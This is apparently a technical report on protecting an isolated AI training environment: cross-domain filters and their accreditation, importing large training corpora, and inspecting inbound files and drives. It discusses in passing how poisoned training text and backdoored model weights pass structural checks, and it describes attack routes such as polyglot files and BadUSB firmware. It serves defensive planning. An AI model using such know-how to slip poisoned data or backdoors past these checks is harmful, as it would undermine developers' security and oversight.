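That attacker can still send false data in a valid format. A compromised transformation engine could change a flaw's severity from 9.8 to 2.0, and the record would pass every check. Two engines from different suppliers could process the same file and compare results, which would make this attack harder but would require more equipment.

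Some British government departments avoid transforming a complex file by "wrapping" it for the crossing and unwrapping it on the other side. A supplier's brochure, *Secure UK government networks & systems*, points out that someone must still verify the unwrapped file and remove active code. Wrapping therefore delays the dangerous step until the file is behind the gateway.

### How the United States approves a system

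US approval covers the product, the site and the connection separately. The central body is the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, part of the National Security Agency (NSA). According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the office writes the security requirements, oversees testing and studies threats to cross-domain systems. A presentation published by INCOSE, a systems-engineering society, traces the office's national authority to a White House memorandum of January 2022. Instruction 8540.01 uses the office's older name, the Unified Cross Domain Services Management Office.

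NSA's design strategy, Raise the Bar, applies to cross-domain solutions that protect classified US government information and to those that vendors sell for export. NSA keeps the detailed standards on Intelink, a set of government networks, so an outside buyer cannot easily compare a product with those standards. Vendors often summarise the main principles as RAIN, meaning that security checks should be redundant, always invoked, independent of each other and non-bypassable. One faulty filter should not be enough to let a bad file through, and no file should be able to go around the filters.

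For a military organisation, the Department of Defense sets out roughly this order:

1. The organisation describes its need to a cross-domain support office, including file types, direction of flow and required speed. The office may conclude that it does not need a cross-domain solution at all.
2. A department-wide accreditation group selects a solution. It prefers an existing shared service. Next come products on the baseline list, which have already passed a laboratory assessment, and it considers new technology only if none of these can do the job.
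3. A certified laboratory assesses the product if it is new, has changed significantly or needs a new filter. NSA conducts or oversees penetration tests, in which specialists try to defeat the protections of new products and versions. A new product that passes can join the baseline list if its sponsor shows that there is money to support it.
4. The system's owner deals with all high-risk findings. Assessors then test the installed system at the site under an interim authorisation.
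5. The authorizing official, who accepts the risk on the organisation's behalf, approves the system for operation.
6. The accreditation group, or the risk committee above it, decides whether the system may connect the two networks.

The department therefore makes the final decision on whether to allow the connection, and the authorizing official must give approval first. The department keeps this decision for itself because a bad connection can endanger networks that belong to others. The US Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) makes a similar distinction between authority to operate and authority to connect. It also forbids system owners from buying a cross-domain solution before they have department-level approval.

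The connection approval lasts up to three years, and inspectors must visit at least once in that time. The owner needs permission before changing an operational system. A baseline product can move to a "sunset list" if, for example, its components lose support or testers find a serious flaw. An organisation that wants to keep using it then needs an exception and a plan to replace it.

### Durations and costs

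The published time limits cover special cases. For an urgent military need, the chair of the accreditation group can approve a temporary connection within 24 to 48 hours. An organisation that must move to a shared service has to plan the move within 12 to 18 months. Neither Instruction 8540.01 nor NSA's public page gives a typical duration or price for approval, so claims that the process always takes a certain number of months need better evidence.

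Some costs can be identified. Certified laboratories charge for assessments, and the buyer must pay for a site assessment, trained administrators and support throughout the system's life. An AI developer should ask a vendor when its last two assessments started and finished, and what it would charge to add one file format. The price of adding a format may matter more, because machine-learning tools change their formats more often than government offices do.

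Even the US military has a shorter approval route for cross-domain transfers on removable media. The authorizing official can approve them, and only designated staff may make the transfers. The instruction still requires a documented programme for buying, using and disposing of the media.

### British and Australian practice

UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* reports that NCSC has 13 principles, each describing protection against a particular type of attack. British assessors measure a system against all 13 for the buyer's specific use case, so a system suitable for importing text may be unsuitable for video calls.

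Commercial laboratories already carry out this work. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026), a promotional account, describes how the company assessed a British cross-domain platform under NCSC's Principles Based Assurance scheme. The scheme will keep its 13 principles for now, although NCSC's newer guidance largely replaces them for designing whole systems.

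Under the Ministry of Defence's *Rule 9*, a central architecture team still owns the design of high-threat defence connections. For lower-threat ones, it can instead approve a design that someone else owns.

The British guidance now applies well beyond defence. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) is for any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from a compromise, which fits a leading AI developer well. The guidance assumes that attackers can obtain previously unknown flaws and use several of them together. techUK's *Cross domain*, an event notice from a technology trade association, advertised a briefing with NCSC on 1 October 2026 about using these techniques more widely in industry.

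The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) also warns against relying on one product, because a secure system depends throughout its life on staff and business processes as well as technology. The uses it lists include importing bulk operational data from a sensitive network into a classified one, which is close to what an AI developer would do with a training corpus. For manual imports, a control from the Australian government's security manual, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *ISM-1778*, requires data that fails a security check to stay in quarantine until someone reviews it and decides whether to release it.

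New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) requires agencies to scan imported data for malicious and active content. It also recommends regularly auditing the logs, which can reveal unusual activity that wouldn't be apparent from any single failed file.

### What a filter can check in machine-learning files

Existing filters work best on formats that governments already exchange, such as office documents, images and fixed-format messages. NSA writes inspection guidance for the formats that the US military uses. Smooks (2021), an open-source project, shows how a filter could check files in NITF, a military image format, against a formal description of their structure. It argues that a verification engine should also handle files of any size, send invalid data elsewhere for investigation and have source code that outsiders can examine.

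Machine-learning files vary greatly in how well they suit this treatment:

| Material | What a filter can confirm | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Text training records | Fields, lengths and permitted characters | Whether the text will teach the model something harmful |
| Images | Dimensions and number of pixels after decoding | Whether the pixels contain a planted pattern |
| Model weights in a simple tensor format | Names, shapes and sizes agree | Whether the model has a backdoor |
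| Containers | The list of contents, file paths and digests | What the programs inside will do |
| Drivers and firmware | File headers and the vendor's signature | What the compiled code will do |

Text is the best fit for this kind of filtering. A developer can convert web pages into records with a few fields, such as an identifier, a source address and the text itself. A verifier can then reject records that contain control characters or overlong fields. These checks protect the programs that read the text, but they don't catch poisoned sentences, because those are also valid text.

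Data volume is a practical obstacle because a filter that processes 100 megabytes per second needs about 116 days to filter a petabyte. If the records are independent of each other, ten filters running in parallel need about 12 days, but the site would have to keep all ten configured identically.

Model weights consist largely of tensors, which are arrays of numbers. The safetensors format begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. If the header declares a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 16-bit numbers, that tensor must occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes. A verifier can reject any other length, as well as gaps or overlaps between tensors. These checks stop malformed files from causing errors in the loading program. They cannot detect a backdoor, because its weights are ordinary numbers in a valid file. Rebuilding the file would not remove the backdoor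 either, because the new copy would contain the same numbers.

Some model files can run code when loaded. Converting them to safetensors on a disposable machine outside the isolated environment is useful because the new files hold only a text header and numbers. But conversion changes a file's digest, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. Staff in the staging area should check the original signature before conversion, then record the digests of both versions and sign the new one.

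Compiled code is the hardest content to filter. A filter can confirm that a driver has a correctly formed header and that its sections fit inside the file, but malicious drivers can pass these checks too. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Testers can still find many malicious programs, but no structural rule can separate all harmful programs from harmless ones.

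A filter also cannot rebuild a driver from "safe" parts as it can a document, because every instruction may be necessary and any change breaks the signature. Containers have the same problem. Their file lists follow a published structure, but the files themselves include compiled programs, often many of them.

For these files, checks on origin and behaviour must replace most structural filtering. Microsoft describes a quarantine process for outside software, such as operating-system images, and stresses that a team should apply the same validation checks each time. Otherwise, one image may get a full test and the next only a malware scan, even though the import log shows both as approved.

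### Whether a private laboratory should buy an assessed product

Buying such a filter will probably not be simple. In its discussion of control AC-4, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in the SL5 draft, NIST says that advanced filtering, detailed content analysis and stronger enforcement are "generally not available in commercial off-the-shelf products". Specialist vendors do sell cross-domain products, so a company may not have to build its own, but an ordinary firewall or malware scanner is unlikely to be an adequate substitute.

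A private laboratory may have nobody to accredit its filter. Instruction 8540.01 covers military systems and their connections to partners such as defence contractors, so it does not apply to a company that trains an unclassified model on its own network. Such a company also cannot use the shared services that can save a military unit a separate approval. The cloud version described in ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* is also for government organisations.

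The company would therefore have to accept the risk itself. For physical facilities, Thiergart and colleagues make the company's chief security officer or site security manager the accreditation authority. The company could give the same person authority over its import filter, but that person may face pressure from colleagues who are waiting for data for a training run. An outside assessment, perhaps by a laboratory with experience of the British scheme, would make the decision more independent.

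There are still good reasons to buy a government-assessed product. Specialists have already tried to break it, and NSA's office tracks threats to systems of its kind. A baseline product also comes with a commitment to maintenance. Few AI companies could test a home-made filter against the kind of attacker the SL5 draft assumes.

The case against using an approved filter is strongest for software and research formats. A laboratory assessment applies to a particular version and configuration. The US process requires another assessment for a new filter, though the laboratory need only retest the affected controls. If reassessment took six months and a format changed every three, the approved filter would always be out of date. Bachicha notes that, even within government, the US national laboratories have different problems from the usual cross-domain customer. US export controls cover these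 systems, so a company may also need an export licence to use one at a foreign site.

A sensible compromise is to use an assessed product for text, documents, images and vulnerability lists, and to keep the formats it accepts as stable as possible. Containers, drivers and other code can take a separate route with checks on signatures, origin and behaviour. The company shouldn't weaken the filter to let code through, because a rule that accepts arbitrary binary files would accept almost anything.

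An attacker who cannot get a malicious document through the filter may put it inside a container and send it through the separate code route instead. The code route should therefore accept only named packages from approved signers, with digests that match the staging record, and send any documents or datasets inside them to the filter. A steady rise in the share of imports that use the code route is an early sign that staff or an attacker have found it easier to use than the filter.

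## Moving a training corpus inside

Filters can check plain text better than any other training material, and text is small enough to send over a modest link. Fifteen trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) take up about 60 terabytes at 4 bytes each, while raw web pages, images and video take up petabytes. How long an import takes therefore depends largely on how much the developer processes the data before it crosses the boundary.

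### How large a corpus is

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts most training sets for language models between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, or 0.8 to 80 terabytes at 4 bytes per token. Several recent training sets fall within that range. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a mix of about 450 billion tokens, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) about 8.2 trillion, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) about 10.6 trillion. Public web corpora can be larger. According to *UltraX* (2026), RedPajama-v2 contains about 30 trillion tokens, which would take up 120 terabytes at the same 4 bytes per token.

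Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies billions of web pages and publishes the results. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists 2.14 billion pages. The compressed raw files total 84.78 tebibytes, or about 93 terabytes, and expand to nearly 400 terabytes when unpacked. A tebibyte is 10 per cent larger than a terabyte, so a planner who confuses them will buy too little storage. A version with only the extracted text is 6.4 terabytes. Common Crawl's whole archive is several petabytes.

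Cleaning shrinks the text much further. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a widely used set of cleaned English web pages, holds 18.5 trillion tokens in 50.4 terabytes. That is only 2.7 bytes per token because the files are compressed. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would need about 41 terabytes. Each of the six crawls that Hugging Face added for 2025 takes up between 0.42 and 0.56 terabytes. *FineWeb2*, a companion set for other languages, took up roughly 8 terabytes on first release, according to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's catalogue entry (2025).

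Published dataset sizes need checking before anyone orders disks. Hugging Face lists a 100-billion-token sample at 277 gigabytes but a 350-billion-token sample at only 388 gigabytes. At the same size per token, the larger sample would need about 970 gigabytes, so the 388-gigabyte figure is probably wrong.

Image and video corpora can be much larger than text corpora. A billion images of 500 kilobytes each come to 500 terabytes. A million hours of video at 2 gigabytes an hour come to 2 petabytes, more than thirty times the size of the 60-terabyte text corpus. These file sizes are planning assumptions and vary greatly with resolution. A developer who will train on small images can shrink them outside the environment and avoid transferring most of the data.

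### Filtering outside or inside

A developer can clean the data outside and import the result, or import the raw data and clean it inside. Hugging Face's cleaning procedure, for example, removes pages from blocked websites, extracts the main text from each raw page, discards text that is probably not English, applies quality rules and removes near-duplicates. It also replaces email addresses and public IP addresses.

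The volume of data is a strong reason to filter a web crawl outside the isolated environment. A recent raw crawl is roughly 200 times the size of the cleaned English text that Hugging Face keeps from a crawl. A developer who wants other languages will keep more, but will still discard most of the bytes. Importing raw pages would also expose programs inside the environment to malformed HTML.

The drawback is that an intruder on the outside cluster can change what the model will read. They can add, remove or alter documents before anyone calculates a digest, and every later check will pass. Importing raw data instead prevents the intruder from tampering with the filtered result, although the web pages themselves may still contain planted text.

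The developer can partly check the outside cluster by repeating some of its work. Each FineWeb record names the raw Common Crawl file it came from. A team could obtain some of those raw files separately, extract the text again on a machine that the main cluster cannot reach, and compare the result with the cluster's output. If an intruder altered 1 per cent of 60,000 files, checking 300 random files would find at least one altered file about 95 per cent of the time. If the intruder made a small, targeted change to only ten files, the same check would find at least one of them about 5 per cent of the time.

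This check is also harder to apply to deduplication. Whether deduplication keeps a page depends on the other pages in the crawl, so nobody can tell from one raw file whether the cluster correctly dropped a page. To check that, the team would have to repeat deduplication on a whole crawl.

Doing at least some of the filtering inside helps keep the filtering rules secret. RAND treats data and algorithms as separate inputs to AI, so its framework for protecting algorithmic insights does not directly cover data recipes. But a data recipe, like an algorithmic insight, can leak through a few lines of code. *OPEN-1B* keeps documents from an educational subset of FineWeb only if they score at least 3 for educational value. That rule is one short sentence, and it discards about three-quarters of the subset. If a company discovers a better rule and runs it on an outside cluster, anyone who breaks into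 the cluster can learn the rule.

If the raw data stays outside, re-filtering it means importing only the filtered result, which is much smaller. In May 2024, Hugging Face found a bug in its deduplication and reissued 11 crawls. Those crawls total 6.4 terabytes in the current release and would cross a 10-gigabit link in under an hour and a half, whereas importing the raw versions could take more than a week. A large raw copy inside becomes more useful if researchers want to test a new filter every few days, because they would otherwise have to wait for each filtered version to be screened and approved.

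It is usually best to divide the work between the outside cluster and the isolated environment. The outside cluster can use public code to extract text, identify languages and remove obvious junk and duplicates. It should keep more data than training will need. The secret classifiers, the thresholds and the proportions of each source can then stay inside. For a text corpus, this might mean importing 100 or 200 terabytes to train on 60, but being able to change the recipe privately is well worth the extra volume.

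Many developers leave the broad cleaning to someone else. *OPEN-1B* relies on its sources' quality filters and adds only three simple ones. It does no further deduplication, so pages that appear in two of its sources remain in the mix twice. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* uses public datasets as distributed. A site that does the same is trusting the publisher as well as its own outside cluster.

Converting the text into token numbers before importing it is less attractive. With a vocabulary of up to 65,536 tokens, each number fits in 2 bytes, so 15 trillion tokens take up 30 terabytes. Larger vocabularies are common, and storing their token numbers at 4 bytes each saves nothing over plain text. Token numbers are also harder to inspect than text, and changing the vocabulary would mean importing the whole corpus again.

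### How long the link takes

The minimum transfer time is the number of bytes multiplied by eight and divided by the link's speed in bits per second. For one petabyte at 10 gigabits per second, that is 8 × 10^15 / 10^10 = 800,000 seconds, or 9.3 days.

| Material | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cleaned English crawl | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 15 trillion tokens of text | 60 TB | 13 hours | 80 minutes |
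| One raw crawl | 93 TB | 21 hours | 2 hours |
| A large image or video set | 1 PB | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| Many years of raw crawls | 5 PB | 46 days | 4.6 days |

Real transfers take longer. If the sender adds 25 per cent extra data to make up for lost packets (forward error correction) and the link averages 80 per cent of its rated speed, the time grows by a factor of 1.25 / 0.8, or about 1.56. The petabyte then takes 14.5 days at 10 gigabits per second, or 29 days if the sender transmits everything twice.

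A link of 10 gigabits per second is enough for text alone, because even by the pessimistic calculation, 60 terabytes would arrive in less than a day. Paying for 100 gigabits makes sense if the developer imports video or raw crawls in bulk, although inspection may well be slower than either link.

### Drives and transfer appliances

Large hard drives now hold 30 terabytes or more. Filling 30 terabytes at 250 megabytes per second takes 33 hours. A petabyte needs 34 such drives, and a team that fills them all at once also finishes in 33 hours. But the staging storage must then supply 8.5 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a 68-gigabit-per-second network link. If the storage is slower, copying takes longer.

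After the corpus is copied onto the drives, someone has to read every drive again inside, which takes another 33 hours. A separate scanning station that reads the drives in full before releasing them adds 33 more. The petabyte therefore takes a little over four days plus the journey, compared with 9.3 days on a perfect 10-gigabit link and 22 hours on a perfect 100-gigabit one. Sixty terabytes on two full drives would take as long as the petabyte on 34, but spread over 12 drives, with 5 terabytes on each, it would take about 17 hours.

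Custody also takes staff time. The team should record each drive's serial number, put the drives in numbered tamper-evident bags and log every handover. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times in the zones that house the isolated network, and a fully cleared employee to escort anyone without the highest clearance. A courier would therefore hand the drives over at the entrance, and the site would need two cleared people on shift to receive them.

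Drives that have been connected inside the environment should stay there, either to be used as storage or to be destroyed. Sending them back out for the next batch would save the price of 34 drives, but it would let an insider carry out up to a petabyte of data.

Cloud companies rent out transfer appliances, which are rugged boxes of disks with a built-in computer. The choice has narrowed:

| Appliance | Capacity | Time to fill at the stated top speed | Status in October 2026 |
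|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Data Box 525 | 525 TB | 21 hours | Offered |
| Google Transfer Appliance TA300 | About 300 TB | At least 7 hours, limited by its network port | Offered |
| AWS Snowball Edge | 210 TB | 39 hours | Closed to new customers |

Microsoft sells 120-terabyte and 525-terabyte Azure boxes, and says the larger one transfers large files at about 7 gigabytes per second. It has retired the one-petabyte Azure Data Box Heavy, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure Data Box Heavy?*, so moving a petabyte now takes two of the larger boxes. Google Cloud says its appliance takes about three weeks end to end, which is longer than a well-run 10-gigabit link would need to transfer a petabyte.

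Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is leaving this business. It no longer accepts new Snowball customers and will end support in its commercial regions on 31 December 2026. Existing customers with active jobs in its US government regions or its regions for classified work are exempt. AWS directs other customers to online transfers, partner companies or its Data Transfer Terminals, where they bring their own drives and upload over a fast connection. AWS (2026) announced six more terminals in February, bringing the total to ten locations in six countries. Using a terminal can cost up to $500 an hour, according to Woollacott's *AWS opens physical sites for fast data uploads*.

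These appliances are better suited to carrying data to the staging area than into the isolated environment. They are built mainly to move a customer's data into the provider's cloud, and the provider expects them back. Connecting one inside would let in an outside computer that later leaves with its disks. Microsoft's *What is Azure Data Box?* describes encryption, tamper-evident stickers and disk wiping after each upload. Wiping protects the previous customer's data, but it doesn't prove that nobody has altered the device's firmware. It is safer to unload the appliance in the staging area and carry the data inside on new drives that the site owns.

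### Packing, sending and checking the shards

A shard is one of the many files into which a team divides a corpus. Suppose the team has 60 terabytes of cleaned text and a diode. It could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the text into 60,000 compressed shards of about 1 gigabyte, and group them into 60 batches of 1 terabyte.
2. Write a manifest for each batch. This is a list with every shard's name, size, number of records and digest.
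3. Encrypt the shards, and add the digest of each encrypted file to the manifest.
4. Give the manifest a batch number and the digest of the previous manifest, then sign it with the staging area's private key.
5. Send the manifest, the shards, and the manifest again in case the first copy was lost.
6. Inside, check the manifest's signature, then each encrypted shard's size and digest. Decrypt only the shards that match.
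7. Check the digest and record count of each decrypted shard before releasing it to training storage.

One gigabyte is a sensible shard size, close to the 932-megabyte average of Common Crawl's raw files. If shards are much larger, each failure takes longer to repair. Millions of tiny files slow down many storage systems, so image collections need to be packed into larger files. Purdue RCAC (2026), a university computing centre, offers its local copy of one crawl's text in packed formats as well as in 100,000 separate files.

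The manifests are small: at 250 bytes per shard, all 60 manifests total 15 megabytes. Calculating the digests for 60 terabytes takes about 17 core-hours at 1 gigabyte per second per processor core, and the team can do it while copying the files.

Encryption matters most for carried drives, which someone could lose or steal. The site can generate a key pair inside and take the public key out once, during installation. The staging area encrypts each batch with that public key, so only the private key inside can decrypt it. Each batch has to be compressed before it is encrypted, because encrypted data barely compresses.

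The sender has no automatic way to learn that a shard has failed. If one shard in 1,000 fails, the first pass of a 60,000-shard corpus leaves about 60 missing. If failures are independent, a second complete pass reduces the expected number to 0.06 but takes another 13 hours. For a petabyte, a second pass takes another nine days, so adding repair shards is faster. With two repair shards for every 20 original shards, the receiver can rebuild any two missing from the group, and traffic grows by 10 per cent.

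With training data, unlike software, the team can also proceed without the missing shards. Losing 60 of 60,000 removes 0.1 per cent of the text, which will rarely matter if the losses are random. The team should check that they are, because if most of the missing shards come from one source or language, someone may be removing them deliberately to influence what the model learns.

Finally, the team has to record lineage, meaning where each document came from and what happened to it. FineWeb's records are a good model. Each includes an identifier, the web address, the crawl date and the path of the raw file. The team should add the version of the filtering code, its settings and the batch number. It should also keep an index from documents to training runs, because the web address is lost when the text is converted to token numbers.

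### Updates and removal requests

Monthly additions are much easier to move than the original corpus. At 10 gigabits per second, a month's cleaned English crawl takes about seven minutes to transfer, and a raw crawl takes less than a day.

Much of each crawl consists of addresses that Common Crawl has visited before. The August 2026 crawl included 0.7 billion new addresses among 2.14 billion pages, and Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists only 479 million among 2.10 billion. To remove everything already imported, the outside cluster would have to keep a record of what is inside. Hugging Face found that models did better when trained on crawls deduplicated separately rather than together. If that holds for a site's own data, the site can deduplicate and import each month's crawl without comparing it to earlier ones.

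Some updates replace old data. Hugging Face has twice reissued faulty crawls, so a manifest needs a field that names the batch being replaced. Without one, the old and new versions may both end up in the training mix.

Removal requests can arrive long after an import. Hugging Face removed certain domains from FineWeb after a legal notice, and it has a form for people who find their personal information in the data. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes publishers' objections to Common Crawl's copies. When a dataset's maintainer deletes something, the copy inside does not change, so staff outside have to watch the change logs of every imported dataset.

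They can send the deletions inward as a signed list of addresses and document identifiers. A million addresses of 100 bytes each take up 100 megabytes. The training software can skip listed documents immediately, and staff can later rewrite the shards and sign new manifests. They should also search for copies at other addresses. These steps don't change a model that has already trained on the text.

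An attacker could forge a removal list to strip a whole subject from the corpus, so a person should review any list that would delete an unusually large share of one source. If the requester needs confirmation, an employee outside the environment can write it after a colleague inside reports that the deletion is complete.

### Web pages for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Some tasks involve searching the web, which an isolated environment cannot allow because each search query is an outbound message. A million queries a day at 100 bytes each could carry 100 megabytes of stolen material, and a 50-kilobyte design note would fit in 500 queries.

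The usual substitute is a frozen copy of part of the web, kept inside the environment with a search engine. The extracted text of one crawl needs 6.4 terabytes, plus space for the index. One advantage for training is that the same query always returns the same pages, so researchers can repeat an experiment exactly. Under the SL5 draft, the search engine would fit best inside the Weight Enclave with the model, because Thiergart and colleagues would limit outbound bandwidth from the enclave in hardware and suggest placing systems that need high data volumes within it.

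Crawled data is already somewhat out of date when it arrives inside. Common Crawl collected the pages in its August crawl between 7 and 20 August and published them on the 24th, so they were 4 to 17 days old before filtering could start. Purdue did not download the January 2026 crawl until 7 March. For tasks about recent events, the staging area can collect pages from a chosen list of news and reference sites each day and send them into the isolated environment.

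A model will also follow links to pages that are missing from the copy. The search tool should report these pages as unavailable, and researchers should remove tasks that depend on them, or the model will receive low rewards because of gaps in the environment. Exporting a list of the missing addresses so that staff can fetch the pages could leak information, because the model's own behaviour determines what is on the list. Staff outside can instead widen the collection according to a fixed rule, such as adding the most frequently linked sites.

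### When a transfer goes wrong

If a shard is truncated in transit, its size and digest will not match the manifest. If it was already incomplete when the team wrote the manifest, both will match. In a comparable case, Hugging Face's software skipped some documents in nine crawls from 2024. The corrected versions added about 400 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of what those crawls now contain. A digest could not have revealed the gap, but comparing token counts with those of neighbouring crawls might have.

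Truncation can also occur within a single document. Common Crawl cuts off pages at 5 mebibytes, and before March 2025 the limit was 1 mebibyte. A cluster of raw documents at exactly one of those sizes is a sign of truncation. Long reports and PDFs are the most likely to be cut off.

The pattern of manifest mismatches helps locate their cause. A few scattered failures suggest lost packets or a bad disk. If every shard in a batch fails, the team probably sent the wrong manifest or changed the compression after calculating the digests. A shard that fails the same way on every pass probably changed outside the isolated environment after the team signed the manifest.

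Files on a carried drive that are not listed in the manifest often mean that someone reused the disk without erasing it. A serial number already in the custody log is stronger evidence of reuse. Staff should quarantine the drive even if all the expected shards are intact.

Slow storage can pass a short test and fail in production. Suppose a 100-gigabit link delivers 12.5 gigabytes per second to a system with a 10-terabyte flash cache, which empties onto hard drives at 5 gigabytes per second. The cache gains 7.5 gigabytes every second and fills after about 22 minutes, so a ten-minute test would show no problem. Once the cache is full, the receiver starts to drop packets and many consecutive shards fail. A test should continue well past that point, with digest checks running because they use the same disks.

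## Inspecting inbound files and media

A malicious file can still match its recorded digest, so the team has to inspect the contents before approving it. A typical inspection line has seven steps:

1. Staff read the delivered drive at a media kiosk, a dedicated station that scans removable media before anyone may use them inside.
2. Software identifies each file's type from its contents.
3. It unpacks archives under fixed limits.
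4. Several malware scanners check the unpacked files.
5. Suspicious items run in a sandbox, a disposable computer that holds nothing valuable.
6. Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) parses each suitable file and builds a clean copy from the permitted parts.
7. Staff copy the approved files to fresh drives, which go inside and never leave.

Files that the team downloaded itself skip the first step. At a site with a data diode, the one-way link can replace the last.

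### The kiosk and the drives

NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (SP 1334, 2025) is a two-page guide for operational technology, the systems that run factories and power plants, but most of its advice also suits an AI site. NIST treats storage devices from other sources as untrusted and recommends scanning media before and after use. It also recommends logging each drive's serial number, write-protecting drives that staff only need to read, and turning off Autorun, which can start a program as soon as someone inserts a disk. If a computer cannot scan media itself, staff should use an approved alternate device, such as a scanning kiosk.

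The guide does not discuss USB devices that pose as keyboards. A USB device's firmware identifies it to the computer as a disk, a keyboard or something else. An attacker can alter a memory stick's firmware so that the stick connects as a keyboard and types commands, as Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell demonstrated in 2014. A malware scanner will not find this attack because the malicious code is not in any of the stick's files.

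The kiosk should therefore reject any delivered USB device that is not plain storage. Linux, for example, can keep a new device inactive until a rule allows its type. If the log shows a new keyboard when someone connected a disk, staff should keep the device for investigation. A list of permitted serial numbers gives less protection, because altered firmware can report any number.

Hard drives also have firmware, and the security company Kaspersky reported in 2015 that an espionage group had reprogrammed it on drives from several manufacturers. Altered firmware could return a harmless file to the kiosk and a malicious one to the next computer. Reformatting the drive would not remove the altered firmware. The site can protect against this by keeping every delivered drive from going past the kiosk and by checking every digest again inside.

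An infected kiosk could also contaminate the fresh drives. To make this harder, one machine can read the delivered drives and pass the files through a diode to a second machine, which inspects them and writes the fresh drives. Staff can restore the first machine from a trusted copy after each delivery.

### Identifying and unpacking files

*Magika* (2024) explains that a sequence of bytes has no trustworthy label for its format. Software therefore has to infer the type from patterns in the contents. The paper's tool, also called Magika, does this with a neural network. It recognises more than 200 types, according to *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026), but examines only three regions of each file and reports the single most probable type.

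A polyglot is a file that is valid in two or more formats, so a tool that reports only one format will miss at least one other. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, found 15 real attack chains that used polyglots. They tested five existing identification tools, and the best reached an F1 score of 93.32 per cent at separating polyglots from ordinary files. (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and 100 per cent is perfect.) The best score for naming every format in a file was 83.74 per cent. Their own detector scored 99.20 per cent at separating polyglots from ordinary files, but on files that their own program had generated.

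For training data, a strict parser avoids much of this guesswork. The sender declares each delivery's file formats in advance, and the parser must account for every byte of every file. A supposed JPEG with 40 kilobytes of data after its end marker goes into quarantine.

Unpacking needs limits because a small archive can expand enormously. A well-known test file, 42.zip, is 42 kilobytes and unpacks through several layers to about 4.5 petabytes. The unpacking program should count the bytes as it writes them, since the size recorded in an archive may be false. Common Crawl's raw web files expand about 4.3 times, so a limit of 20 times the compressed size would allow them. The program should also limit the number of files, the depth of nested archives and the time spent unpacking.

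The inspection system should reject archives that contain links or file paths leading outside the target folder. OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, describes how someone with local access could make Hugging Face's widely used datasets library write extracted files to the wrong place. Password-protected archives should go back to the sender because scanners can't read them.

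### Scanning and sandboxing

Signature scanning compares a file with patterns from known malware. It is fast and produces few false alarms, but it misses anything new. Heuristic scanning looks for suspicious traits, such as code in a document that tries to start a program. It can find unfamiliar malware but flags more harmless files.

Multi-engine scanning runs several vendors' products on the same file. Three products that each missed 10 per cent of malicious files would together miss only 0.1 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but their mistakes are often related. Koch and colleagues cite a 2020 test in which four commercial products detected none of 199 malicious polyglots that combined a JPEG image with a Java program. They suspect that all four products treated the files as images and never examined the Java part. They also cite a 2012 study in which ambiguous files evaded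 20 of 36 malware detectors.

More engines also mean more false alarms. If each of five engines wrongly flags one harmless file in 10,000, a delivery of a million files produces about 500 alarms. A site should test the line on a normal delivery and count the alarms before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

A file that was never scanned can look like a clean one. Hugging Face runs the open-source scanner ClamAV on every file that users upload, and its *Malware Scanning* page warns that a file with no result may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. By default, ClamAV also skips files above 100 megabytes and reports no problem unless an administrator turns on a warning. A corpus in one-gigabyte shards could therefore pass unscanned. To test for this, staff can put a copy of EICAR, a harmless 68-character file that scanners recognise by agreement, inside a full-sized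 test shard each day and check that the scanner raises an alarm.

Running an item in a sandbox can reveal behaviour that a scan misses, because software records which files the item changes, which programs it starts and which network addresses it tries to reach. But a run that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence of safety. A program that waits ten minutes before acting will look harmless in a five-minute test, and one that acts only when it finds an accelerator will do nothing in a sandbox without one. At least some of the sandboxes used for machine-learning packages should therefore have the same GPU model as the isolated environment.

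### Rebuilding training data

CDR rebuilds files rather than trying to recognise malware. For a photograph, it decodes the pixels, discards everything else and writes a new image. Koch and colleagues built ImSan, a tool that does this, and it cleaned every image polyglot in a random subset that they checked by hand. This is encouraging for images, but they did not test commercial CDR products or cover the full range of document formats. Buyers should therefore test a vendor's promise of complete protection. One simple test is to hide marked text in comments, metadata and the space after a file's end, then search the rebuilt copies for it.

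Rebuilding files works well for machine-learning data because developers usually need only a few fields from each record. The rebuilt file should use one plain, canonical format, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.

| Format | How to rebuild it | What may break |
|---|---|---|
| JSON, a text format for records | Parse each record, keep the permitted fields and write them in a fixed order | Large identifiers, if the parser rounds them |
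| Parquet, a compressed table format | Read the permitted columns and write a new file without custom metadata | Label names and column types that a library stores in the metadata |
| Images | Decode the pixels and write them in one image format | Rotation, colour profiles and some image quality |

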